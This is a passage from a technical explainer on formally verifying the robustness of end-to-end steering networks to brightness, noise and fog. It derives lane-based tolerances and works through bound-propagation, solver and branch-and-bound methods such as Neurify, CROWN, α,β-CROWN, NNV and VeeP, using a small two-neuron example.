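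For a network that outputs 1/r, as NVIDIA's does, the wheelbase drops out of the formula. For small angles d/L equals 1/r, so the sideways movement is v²T²/2 times the error in 1/r. The tolerance is then 0.0049 per metre. On a straight road, an error of that size sends the car round a curve with a radius of about 205 m.

The derivation assumes a car that starts in the middle of the lane and points along it, so it allows the disturbance the full 0.668 m. However, the choice of reference leaves the network's ordinary errors out of the deviation, even though they use up some of the same room. One of the arterial networks strayed 0.42 m from the centre even in clear conditions, leaving only 0.25 m. For that distance, the formula gives 0.31 degrees.

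### How long a 30-degree error takes to leave the lane

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ghalan and colleagues compared their tolerances, but the lane formula allows it. Solved for time, it is

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2Ly}{v^2 d}} .$$

The following times are a new calculation, with the older tolerances applied to the car, lane and speed of 2026:

| Tolerance | Angle at the road wheels | Time to use up 0.668 m |
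|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees of the road wheels | 30° | 0.3 s |
| 30 degrees of a steering wheel geared 15 to 1 | 2.0° | 1.2 s |
| 10 degrees of a steering wheel geared 15 to 1 | 0.67° | 2.1 s |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 0.84° | 1.85 s |

(At 30 degrees the small-angle approximation is poor, but the exact circular path also gives 0.3 s. A real car would take longer, because its wheels need time to turn and its tyres would slide.)

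On the more likely reading, the 2018 tolerance is therefore about 2.4 times the 2026 one, rather than 36 times. The 10-degree limit is slightly stricter than the limit derived from the lane. All of this holds at 20 miles per hour. At 40 miles per hour, a car with a steady error of 30 degrees at the steering wheel runs out of room in 0.6 s.

A loose tolerance makes a "safe" verdict less reassuring and a "violated" verdict more serious. In the 2018 check, a "safe" verdict can still allow a steady steering error that would take a slow car out of its lane in little more than a second. A "violated" verdict means the verifier has found an image that changes the steering by more than that.

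### The reaction horizon

The least certain number in the derivation is T, which Ghalan and colleagues call the closed-loop reaction horizon. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. If the car drifts left, the next frame shows the road from a different position, and the network may steer back. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* describes how NVIDIA trained for this correction by including simulated views from off-centre positions, paired with commands that return the car to the middle. How quickly the correction comes depends on the network, the road and the disturbance, and the bicycle model includes none of these.

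Ghalan and colleagues therefore fitted T to driving. They found the steering bias at which the car began to leave the lane on laps of the highway route, which gave T = 1.85 s, and used the same value on the arterial route without refitting. The highway laps helped set the criterion, so they aren't a fully independent test of it. The arterial route is a better test, but it is only one more road in the same simulator, at the same speed.

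They also report that every highway verdict stays the same across a range of T in which the largest value is 1.7 times the smallest. The tolerance depends on the square of T, so it varies by a factor of 2.9 over that range, and the highway verdicts therefore don't depend on a precise choice of T. The range includes 1.5 s, roughly the time a surprised human driver needs to react. That makes the value plausible, but there is no particular reason to expect the same delay from a network that issues a command every 0.2 s.

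They claim no such margin for the arterial, where one failure at an intermediate fog strength has a bias of 1.01 times the tolerance. Shortening T by one per cent would bring it back within the tolerance.

### One frame or a whole lap

The tolerance of 0.84 degrees applies to an error that lasts 1.85 s, while the condition |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ applies to a single frame. At one command every 0.2 s, a single-frame error of 0.84 degrees moves the car 8 mm sideways before the next command and leaves its heading wrong by half a degree, which the network can correct. But a steering error of half a degree held for 2.4 s uses up the whole 0.668 m. A single-frame limit therefore rejects harmless spikes if it is tight and allows dangerous steady errors if it is loose.

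In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the errors that three networks from the Udacity competition made on recorded image sequences with how the networks behaved when steering a simulated car. Across more than 700 scenarios, many safety violations in the simulator did not show up as large errors on the recorded sequences, because small errors accumulate only when the car is driving.

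Ghalan and colleagues respond to the mismatch by averaging. On the arterial route they take P = 133 camera positions, or poses, one at every eighth command. At pose p they compute Δₚ(sₚ), the change in steering when the disturbance has strength sₚ, with its sign, so that left and right count as opposite. The criterion is

$$\left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\right|\le 0.0120 \quad\text{for every choice of } s_1,\dots,s_P \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

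They argue that a spike that reverses within a few frames cancels out in both the car's path and the average, while an error that keeps its sign affects both.

The average also removes reversals that are far apart. Neighbouring poses are 1.6 s and 14 m apart, and the poses at the two ends of the sum can be more than a kilometre apart. For example, a network that loses the lane markings in the dark might steer straighter than it should, erring to the left on right-hand bends and to the right on left-hand bends. Over a winding lap at a fixed level of darkness, these errors can cancel almost completely, even though the car would leave the road at the first bend.

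The criterion partly guards against this because each pose has its own disturbance strength. The worst case for the left sets the strength to zero wherever the disturbance would push the steering right, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, but the zeros still lower the average. Suppose the disturbance at full strength moves the steering by 1.6 degrees, alternating left and right from pose to pose all the way round. The worst average is then about 0.8 degrees, and the network passes. Yet an error of 1.6 degrees that lasted from one pose to the next would carry a centred car 0.95 m sideways, well out of its lane.

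Averaging over poses can hide large steering errors even when they are all in the same direction. With no deviation elsewhere, the network could be wrong by 5 degrees at 22 poses in a row, about 35 s of driving, and still pass, although an error of that size takes the car to the lane line in under 0.8 s. A 30-degree error of the road wheels at a single pose adds only 0.23 degrees to the average. In the bicycle model, one such command lasting 0.2 s moves the car 0.3 m sideways and turns it 20 degrees away from the lane direction. If the wheels then straighten, the car crosses the line about 0.1 s later.

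Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its single worst frame, but this rejected networks that drive cleanly. It also ranked two test cases in the wrong order, because the case that drove worse had the smaller steering change in its worst frame. No threshold can fix this, since any limit that accepts the better case also accepts the worse one. This is a good argument against judging a network by one frame, but it doesn't justify averaging over the whole lap, since one could average over only some of the frames.

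The derivation itself suggests one. If an error is dangerous when it lasts 1.85 s, the natural quantity is the average over every stretch of about that length, which is nine consecutive commands:

$$\left|\frac{1}{9}\sum_{p=k}^{k+8}\Delta_p(s_p)\right|\le\delta_{\text{tol}}\quad\text{for every starting frame } k .$$

A spike that reverses within a few frames would still average out, but an error-free stretch half a lap away would no longer mask a left-hand error. The verifier would have to bound every frame instead of every eighth, which would take about eight times as much computation. That seems practical, since one test case now takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

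A criterion for short stretches would need its own calibration. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to a bias averaged over the road, and the errors in the stretch where a car leaves its lane may be much larger than that average. Applying the same 0.84 degrees to short stretches might again reject networks that drive cleanly, and only more laps would show whether it does.

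## Computing a range that the steering angle cannot leave

Bound propagation can prove the property |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ by calculating with ranges instead of single images. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the steering angle. If the final range lies between f(x₀) − τ and f(x₀) + τ, the property holds.

The computed range always contains the true one, but it is usually wider. If the computed range extends beyond the tolerance, the network may steer too far, or the excess may arise only because the computed range is wider than the true one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) therefore classes bound propagation as sound but incomplete.

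### Plain intervals

Suppose a neuron computes z = Σwᵢxᵢ + c and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lowest possible z combines the low end of every input that has a positive weight with the high end of every input that has a negative one:

$$z_{\min}=\sum_{w_i>0} w_i l_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i u_i + c .$$

Swapping the two ends gives the highest value. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

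A network with two neurons shows what goes wrong. Let s be a brightness shift between −0.4 and 0.4, and let each neuron average one patch of the image, so that the shift adds directly to both:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;0.2+s),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;0.1+s),\qquad y=h_1-h_2 .$$

On the original frame, s is 0 and the output y is 0.1. A tolerance of 0.22 allows y to range from −0.12 to 0.32.

The input to the first ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.6. The input to the second runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −0.5 to 0.6 for y, well outside the tolerance on both sides.

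The true range of y is 0 to 0.1. When s is below −0.2, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. As s increases from −0.2 to −0.1, only the first is active and y rises to 0.1. Above −0.1, both are active and y stays at 0.1. The output y cannot reach −0.5 because h₁ would have to be 0, which requires a dark image, while h₂ was 0.5, which requires a bright one.

On a real network, plain interval arithmetic loses precision even before the first layer, because it replaces the set of brightness-changed images with the noise box that encloses it.

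### Symbolic intervals

Symbolic intervals avoid part of this loss by storing an equation for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. The method computes a range from the equation only when a ReLU requires one. ReluVal, the predecessor of Neurify, used this method.

A convolution causes no trouble, because it is only a weighted sum repeated across the image. If a kernel with weights wᵢ and constant c covers pixel values pᵢ, a brightness shift gives

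$$\sum_i w_i(p_i+s)+c=\Bigl(\sum_i w_ip_i+c\Bigr)+s\sum_i w_i .$$

Wang and colleagues handle convolutions by multiplying the stored equations by the kernel's weights, as they would multiply ordinary numbers. The result is again a constant plus a multiple of s, and it is exact. Fully connected layers and fixed normalisation work the same way.

Each equation needs only two numbers under a brightness shift, but under noise the equations grow with depth. In Dave, a first-layer neuron depends on 75 pixel values, a second-layer neuron on 1,875, and a neuron in a fully connected layer on all 30,000.

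If s runs only from −0.1 to 0.4, both ReLUs in the small example stay active. The equations then give y = (0.2 + s) − (0.1 + s) = 0.1, whereas plain intervals give −0.4 to 0.6. But over the full range from −0.4 to 0.4, both ReLUs are unstable, and no single straight line describes the output of either. ReluVal then replaces each equation with the range from 0 to u, so the result for y is again −0.5 to 0.6.

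### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

Neurify keeps an equation for an unstable ReLU too, or rather two. If z is the ReLU's input and runs from l (negative) to u (positive), then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from the point (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line is parallel to it and passes through zero. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0 and the lower line at both ends, and in each case the distance is

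$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines has a smaller maximum error. Any valid upper line must pass on or above both ends of the graph, so at z = 0 it can't be lower than the line that joins them. A valid lower line can't be above zero at z = 0, but any line closer to the ReLU at both ends would be.

In the example, the first ReLU has l = −0.2 and u = 0.6. Its slope is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and its largest error 0.15. The second has l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, with a slope of 0.625 and a largest error of 0.1875. Written in terms of s, the limits are

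$$0.15+0.75s\le h_1\le 0.3+0.75s,\qquad 0.0625+0.625s\le h_2\le 0.25+0.625s .$$

The upper limit for y takes the upper line of h₁ and the lower line of h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign. The lower limit does the reverse:

$$-0.1+0.125s\;\le\;y\;\le\;0.2375+0.125s .$$

At s = −0.4 the lower bound is −0.15, and at s = 0.4 the upper bound is 0.2875. The range between them is well under half as wide as the plain one, because most of the dependence on s has cancelled. The upper end is now within the limit of 0.32, but the lower end is 0.03 below the limit of −0.12. The calculation therefore can't establish whether the property holds, although it does hold by a comfortable margin.

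Deeper in the network, a neuron's input has separate lower and upper equations. Neurify computes a range for each and relaxes the two equations separately. Suppose the lower equation ranges from −0.5 to 0.3 and the upper one from −0.2 to 0.6. Using a single range from −0.5 to 0.6 for both would give a largest error of 0.27, while relaxing them separately reduces it to 0.19.

Wang and colleagues tested the relaxation on three handwritten-digit classifiers under noise of 1 to 25 units. Naive interval arithmetic gave output ranges with average widths of 112, 230 and 1,271, which the relaxation reduced to 52, 102 and 624. They don't give the true widths, so these figures don't show how loose the ranges still were.

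### CROWN: from the output back to the pixels

Neurify carries its equations forward from the pixels. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, published in the same year, works backward from the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the steps:

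1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. For an upper limit, replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each that has a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower limit, do the opposite.
3. Each line depends on the ReLU's input, which is a weighted sum of the layer before. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

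Collecting terms before choosing a line gives a tighter result. Suppose two later neurons both read h₁ from the example, with p = max(0, h₁ + 1) and q = max(0, h₁ + 0.5), and the output is p − q. Both new ReLUs are always active, so the output is 0.5. A forward pass replaces h₁ with two lines 0.15 apart before it reaches p and q, so it gives a range of 0.35 to 0.65. A backward pass starts with (h₁ + 1) − (h₁ + 0.5), where h₁ cancels, and gives exactly 0.5.

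The final result is a linear expression in the pixels, a·x + b. Its largest value over a noise set is its value on the original frame plus ε times a number that depends on the norm: the sum of the |aᵢ| for L-infinity noise, the square root of the sum of their squares for L2, and the largest |aᵢ| for L1. Neurify needs a quadratic solver for L2. For a brightness shift, an extra layer in front of the network adds the same amount to every pixel, so only one coefficient remains.

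Step 2 needs the range [l, u] of every ReLU. Treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output gives the tightest ranges, but it takes most of the computing time. Zhang and colleagues give that time as proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples it. The first layer's ranges follow directly from the perturbation set. In Dave, that layer contains 9,600 of the 10,276 ReLUs, so only 676 need a backward pass, compared with 34,120 in NVIDIA's published design. Having a single output shortens only the last pass.

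CROWN also changes the lower line. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so CROWN can use any slope in that range. Zhang and colleagues use 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the same slope, as Neurify does. On two large classifiers with 4 and 7 layers, Zhang and colleagues could certify 19 to 26% more noise with their rule than with Fast-Lin, but the computation took about twice as long.

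An average gain doesn't guarantee a gain on every network. In the two-neuron example, the rule gives both lower lines a slope of 1, and the range for y becomes −0.2 to 0.3. That is wider than Neurify's −0.15 to 0.2875, although the area under each line is smaller. Neither rule accounts for how the output uses the ReLU.

### α-CROWN: slopes chosen for the output

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, made the slopes adjustable in a method now known as α-CROWN. Each unstable ReLU has its own lower slope α between 0 and 1. The program computes the output bound, works out how a small change in each α would move it, adjusts all the slopes to tighten it, and repeats. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound whenever the program stops.

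For the lower limit of y in the example, only the slope for h₁ matters, because h₂ uses its fixed upper line:

$$y\ge \alpha(0.2+s)-(0.25+0.625s).$$

Setting α = 0.625 maximizes the minimum of the right-hand side over the range of s. The terms in s then cancel, leaving −0.125. For the upper limit, the best slope for h₂ is 0.75, which gives 0.225. The new range of −0.125 to 0.225 is tighter than both earlier ones but still extends 0.005 below the lower limit of −0.12.

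No better slope exists, because the three straight-line limits on each ReLU (at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line) form a triangle that contains points the network can't reach. For example, at s = −0.2 the triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.125, which gives y = −0.125, but the network's actual h₂ there is 0.

A linear programming solver, which finds the best value under a list of linear limits, can search the triangles directly and would return the same −0.125. Xu and colleagues explain that optimised slopes give the same bound as the solver if both use the same ranges for the ReLUs. In a deeper network, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the solver, which treats these ranges as fixed, because changing the early slopes also narrows the ranges of later ReLUs and shrinks their triangles. α-CROWN also runs on graphics processors and can be 10 to 100 times faster than the solver.

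*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that each adjustment requires another full pass through the network. On some steering problems, the adjustments help little. When Ghalan and colleagues tried α-CROWN on their blends of clear and degraded frames, it ran far longer than basic CROWN and gave almost no improvement. They explain that α-CROWN helps mainly on sets with many free numbers. That can't be the full explanation, because the two-neuron example has only one and α-CROWN still narrows its range from 0.5 to 0.35. They had also divided each blend into 16 short pieces before bounding it. Few ReLUs are likely to change state within such a short piece, which leaves few slopes to adjust.

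### Star sets

A star set describes all the images in a set, or all the values a layer can produce from them, as a centre plus a mixture of fixed directions. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the latest version of a verifier from Vanderbilt University, define it as

$$x=c+\sum_{i} t_i v_i,\qquad Pt\le q .$$

Here c is the centre, the vᵢ are the directions, and the inequalities Pt ≤ q limit the numbers tᵢ. A brightness set needs one direction, with t between −β and β, while L-infinity noise on Dave needs 30,000. A linear layer acts on the centre and each direction separately, so it transforms the set exactly.

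At an unstable ReLU, NNV's approximate mode adds a direction for the ReLU's output and limits the output to the triangle. For the example, this gives −0.125 to 0.225 without adjusting any slopes, but finding the ends of a range requires solving a linear program. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes a zonotope as a star set in which each t lies between −1 and 1. The ends of its range are easy to compute without a linear program, but a zonotope is always symmetric, so it fits a ReLU's output poorly.

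In the exact mode, NNV divides the set wherever a ReLU changes state. This splits the example into three pieces, where y is 0 up to s = −0.2, 0.2 + s from there to s = −0.1, and 0.1 after that. The combined range is exactly 0 to 0.1, which proves the property.

The exact mode can also return every input that breaks a property. If the upper limit for y were 0.05 instead of 0.32, it would return all shifts above −0.15. An engineer could then see at which light levels the steering fails, whereas most other methods return a single failing image.

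Exact analysis can take too long because the number of pieces can double with every unstable ReLU. Tumlin and colleagues added a sampling mode for such cases, but it gives a probability instead of a proof. A brightness shift is much easier to analyze because it moves the image along a line, and each first-layer ReLU changes state at most once along that line. Dave's 9,600 first-layer ReLUs can therefore divide the line into at most 9,601 pieces, a limit that doesn't hold for noise. Later layers can divide these pieces further, but the total for a brightness shift should stay far below the general worst case.

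### Solvers

A mixed-integer solver handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent an unstable ReLU with output h exactly by adding a switch d that is either 0 or 1:

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le ud,\quad h\le z-l(1-d).$$

The four inequalities force h to be 0 when d = 0 and to equal z when d = 1. If d could take any value in between, they would describe the same triangle as before, so the solver does better than a relaxation only because it tries both settings of the switches. For the example, it would return a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.1. Tight values of l and u still help, because they shrink the triangles that the solver uses along the way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for small networks, the α,β-CROWN team uses ranges from α-CROWN in a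 mixed-integer problem.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions. An engineer gives it the network, the perturbation set and the condition that y is below −0.12 or above 0.32. Marabou then either finds an s that meets these conditions or proves that none exists. Both kinds of solver are complete, but according to Xu and colleagues such solvers typically don't scale well, and Li and colleagues add that they make little use of graphics processors.

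All of these methods benefit from the steering network's single output. To show that a digit classifier keeps its answer, a verifier has to compare the winning class with nine others, while for a steering network it needs only the largest and smallest angles. Ghalan and colleagues average the deviation over 133 camera positions, so they need a number for each position. Bound propagation and mixed-integer solvers provide one, but an SMT solver only returns yes or no for a limit fixed in advance. Each position has its own disturbance strength, so the worst average equals the average of the worst cases, and averaging adds no looseness.

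For brightness or contrast changes on a network of Dave's size, a sensible first choice is to split the range into short pieces and run CROWN on each. Exact star sets are worth trying where CROWN fails. Noise makes many more ReLUs unstable, so α-CROWN has more bounds to improve. Solvers suit the smallest networks, or the few properties that the other methods leave undecided.

### Why wide sets and deep networks give loose ranges

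Let a ReLU's input be m on the original frame and let it move by up to r either way. While r is smaller than |m|, the ReLU is stable and adds no error. Beyond that point, the largest error −ul/(u − l) becomes

$$\frac{r^2-m^2}{2r},$$

which grows towards r/2. A wider set therefore makes more ReLUs unstable and also increases the error of each one. The two-neuron example shows both effects, here with Neurify's relaxation:

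| Shift up to | True range of y | Plain intervals | Relaxed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.1 only | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 only |
| ±0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.175 |
| ±0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.6 | −0.15 to 0.2875 |
| ±0.8 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.9 to 1.0 | −0.375 to 0.494 |

From ±0.2 to ±0.8 the network's true range does not change at all, but the relaxed range becomes five times as wide.

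The problem gets worse with depth because each layer's ranges are computed from those of the layer before. Suppose the next layer contains max(0, y − 0.15). Since y never exceeds 0.1, this ReLU is always inactive and outputs 0. But the relaxed range of y gives it an input range of −0.3 to 0.1375, so the verifier has to treat it as unstable and adds an error of up to 0.094. The weights can also magnify errors. If each layer can triple an error, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.27 after three layers and 2.43 after five. Wang and colleagues prove that the error at the output can grow exponentially in this way, so a tighter relaxation helps most in the early layers.

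Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper steering networks had certified ranges 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons, so they made their networks wider rather than deeper. Some of that difference could come from actual changes in steering rather than looser bounds, since a deeper network may also react more strongly to fog or darkness. Dave has three ReLU layers and NVIDIA's design has eight, so Dave's depth, as well as its size, makes it easier to bound.

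## Splitting the problem until it is decided

In the two-neuron example, the property holds, but Neurify's relaxation can't prove it. The computed range for y is −0.15 to 0.2875, and its lower end falls outside the allowed range of −0.12 to 0.32. The verifier therefore has neither a proof nor a counterexample. Branch and bound divides the set into parts and bounds each one separately, which helps because fewer ReLUs are unstable in a smaller part. The whole set is safe if every part is safe, and one counterexample in any part makes the verdict "violated". A verifier can split the set by the two states of a ReLU or by the range of an input, such as the brightness shift.

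### Neurify's loop

Neurify splits ReLUs, in a procedure that Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement. On a steering network it works like this:

1. Neurify gives a linear solver the two equations that limit the steering angle, together with the limits on the pixels. The solver looks for an image at which the lower equation falls below f(x₀) − τ or the upper one rises above f(x₀) + τ.
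2. If no such image exists, the set is safe.
3. If the solver returns an image, it is only a candidate, because the equations are looser than the network. Neurify runs the real network on it. If the angle leaves the tolerance, the verdict is "violated" and the search ends.
4. If the angle stays within the tolerance, Neurify discards the candidate. It then picks the unstable ReLU with the largest gradient, which is the one whose input has the most influence on the output.
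5. It splits that ReLU into an active and an inactive case. Each case has one more linear condition and one relaxed ReLU fewer, and goes back to step 1.

In the example, the solver returns s = −0.4, where the lower equation gives −0.15. The network's actual output there is 0, so the candidate is false. The gradient doesn't help choose which ReLU to split, because h₁ and h₂ affect y equally but in opposite directions.

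If Neurify splits the first ReLU and keeps the old limits on the second, both cases have a lower bound of −0.125, which is still 0.005 too low. The new candidate counterexample, at s = −0.2, is also false. Splitting the second ReLU in each case gives four cases. With both ReLUs inactive, y is 0. With both active, it is 0.1. With only the first active, it is 0.2 + s, which lies between 0 and 0.1. The fourth case contains no images, because s would have to be both below −0.2 and above −0.1. So y is never negative, which proves the property.

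Splitting the second ReLU first takes less work. Its active case has a range of −0.05 to 0.225 and is immediately safe, so only the inactive case needs another split, which makes three cases instead of four. On a large network, a poor early choice adds far more work, because the verifier repeats the same steps in every case below it. Wang and colleagues found that the running time grew exponentially with the depth of the splitting.

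They also measured how much splitting adds to relaxation, using 100 images and a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs:

| Noise up to | Undecided, relaxation alone | Undecided, with splitting | Safe, with splitting | Violated, with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Splitting mostly produces proofs at a noise level of 5 and only counterexamples at 25. The check is hardest between these levels, so an engineer who sees many timeouts at an intermediate level may get more verdicts by testing both higher and lower levels.

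### Splitting ReLUs inside bound propagation

CROWN is faster than a linear solver, but it cannot use a condition such as "this ReLU is active", which a linear solver handles easily. When the first ReLU is active, h₁ = 0.2 + s, and the old bounds on h₂ give a lower bound on y of −0.05 + 0.375s. This case includes only values of s from −0.2 upwards, but CROWN takes the minimum over the whole range and gets −0.2, at s = −0.4. This is worse than the bound of −0.15 before the split.

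Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by building the condition into the bound. (Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana had both worked on Neurify.) In the example, the new limit is

$$y\;\ge\;-0.05+0.375s-\beta\,(0.2+s),\qquad \beta\ge 0 .$$

Wherever the first ReLU is active, 0.2 + s is at least zero. Subtracting β times this quantity cannot raise the right-hand side when β ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid. With β = 0.375, the terms in s cancel and leave −0.125, the same value the linear solver finds. On a real network, each split ReLU has its own β, and the program adjusts these and the slopes α step by step to tighten the bound.

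The same method narrows the ranges of the other ReLUs. If s is at least −0.2, the lower bound on the second ReLU's input rises from −0.3 to −0.1, and the lower bound on y rises to 0. In the inactive case, the second ReLU must also be inactive, so y is 0. A single split therefore proves the property, whereas a linear solver with fixed ranges would have needed a second round.

On a common set of image-classification problems, β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than splitting with a linear solver. It is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. By then its developers had added a step that removes parts of a subproblem already known to be safe, which more than halved the running time on one group of control problems.

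Choosing which ReLU to split now also involves more than comparing gradients. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that control moving systems, describes filtered smart branching, the default rule in α,β-CROWN. The rule uses a quick estimate to shortlist possible splits, tries each one and keeps the best. Keeping the list short greatly reduces the computation per step but slightly lowers the quality of the choice.

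In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead of one, but only near the start of the search, where a bad choice does the most harm. This change let verifiers solve up to 57% more problems. In the two-neuron example, looking even one split ahead would show that the second ReLU is the better choice.

### Cutting the brightness range

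The alternative is to leave the ReLUs alone and cut the range of s. Cut it at 0. In the right half, from 0 to 0.4, both ReLUs are active and y is exactly 0.1. In the left half, the input of the first ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and that of the second from −0.3 to 0.1. Neurify's relaxation now has slopes of 0.5 and 0.25, which gives

$$0.25s\;\le\;y\;\le\;0.175+0.25s ,$$

or −0.1 to 0.175. Both halves lie within the limits of −0.12 and 0.32, so one cut proves the property. More cuts tighten the range further:

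| Equal pieces | Computed range of y |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 to 0.2875 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 0.175 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.1 (exact) |

In the example, the eight pieces happen to meet exactly where the ReLUs change state. On a real network, many ReLUs change state inside a piece. But if a ReLU's input moves by w across a piece, its relaxation error is at most w/4, so shorter pieces make the errors smaller and leave fewer of them in each piece. Under an unclipped brightness shift, each of Dave's 9,600 first-layer ReLUs changes state at most once, so it can be unstable in only one piece. With 16 pieces, an average of at most 600 of these ReLUs are unstable per piece.

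For a brightness shift, splitting a first-layer ReLU also cuts the range of shifts. In the example, splitting the first ReLU cuts the range at s = −0.2, and splitting the second cuts it at −0.1. ReLU splitting therefore adds little when only one number can vary, so Ghalan and colleagues left it out of their steering study. They used 16 pieces per camera position, or 2,128 for each test case on the arterial road. With only four pieces per position, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, too high to certify.

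For pixel noise, verifiers split ReLUs instead of input ranges, because splitting each of Dave's 30,000 input ranges once would give 2 to the power of 30,000 parts. The verifier PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large ones. Neurify likewise splits ReLUs for noise and bisects the range for brightness and contrast.

With two free numbers, such as brightness and contrast, cutting each range into 16 pieces makes 256 parts. The verifier also has to choose which range to cut next. The simplest rule is to cut the widest, but which range is widest depends on the units. If brightness b runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and contrast c from 0.5 to 1.5, the rule cuts contrast first. On the 0–255 scale, the same brightness range is 102 units wide, so the rule would cut brightness first, although the images are identical. Rules that estimate how much each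 cut would improve the bound avoid this problem.

### Predicting the size of the next piece

Equal pieces have to be short enough for the most difficult part of the range, so they are needlessly short everywhere else. Repeated halving adapts to difficulty, but it spends much of its time on pieces that are still too long to prove. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen built VeeP, a tool that predicts a good length instead.

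VeeP starts at the original image and extends the proved range one step at a time. After each step it records how long the proof took and how much margin the bound left. It then fits two curves to the most recent steps, one for the speed of proof V (the width proved per unit of time) and one for the margin S:

$$V(\delta)=a\,\delta\,e^{-b\delta},\qquad S(\delta)=p+q\,e^{r\delta}.$$

Here δ is the width of the next step, and the other letters are numbers that VeeP estimates. Very short steps waste time because each call to the verifier takes a while, however little it proves. Very long steps are slow because the time grows exponentially with the width. The speed peaks at δ = 1/b. VeeP uses that width if the predicted margin there is positive, and otherwise uses the largest width with a positive predicted margin. On one photograph, it began with two fixed brightness steps of 0.0001 and 0.001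 and then chose 0.0028. A bad prediction slows VeeP down but can't produce a false proof, because an ordinary verifier still has to prove every step.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen first searched a grid for the smallest change that made each classifier fail. They then measured how much of the range up to that point each method could prove. On the smaller networks, VeeP proved 96% on average in 29 minutes. Repeated halving proved 74% in 54 minutes, and equal pieces proved 73% in 62 minutes. Some individual results show where the gap opens:

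| Network and change | VeeP | Repeated halving | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311,000 neurons, brightness | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
| 311,000 neurons, brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
| 444,000 neurons, brightness | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min | 59% in 83 min |
| 600,000 neurons, brightness | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min | not run |

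(The second and fourth rows used eight graphics processors and a limit of three hours, the others one processor and 90 minutes.)

Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal pieces. It took only 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical method given the best length of every step in advance. The tests all used image classifiers, but the idea should also apply to a steering network, where the margin is the distance between the computed bound and the tolerance. If VeeP cannot verify even a step of 0.00001, it treats the network as failing there, without producing an image that shows the failure. An engineer should record such a result as undecided until a run of the network confirms it.

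### The Airbus study and nested sets

An engineer usually wants to know how much change a network can withstand, which means checking many sets around the same frame. Elboher and colleagues did this for the Airbus runway classifier, which labels images taken from a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). The images came from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. The classifier correctly labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images, and the team checked those 1,145 with the verifier Marabou.

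Combining five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 with six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5 gave 30 sets to check for each image. Each image was also checked over nine contrast ranges, from ±0.1 to ±0.9. Marabou had 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours) for each set and 80 hours in total for each image. In the noise and brightness checks, 48 images exceeded the 80-hour limit. The contrast checks all finished, as expected, since only one number varies in them. The classifier was about as robust to contrast as to brightness.

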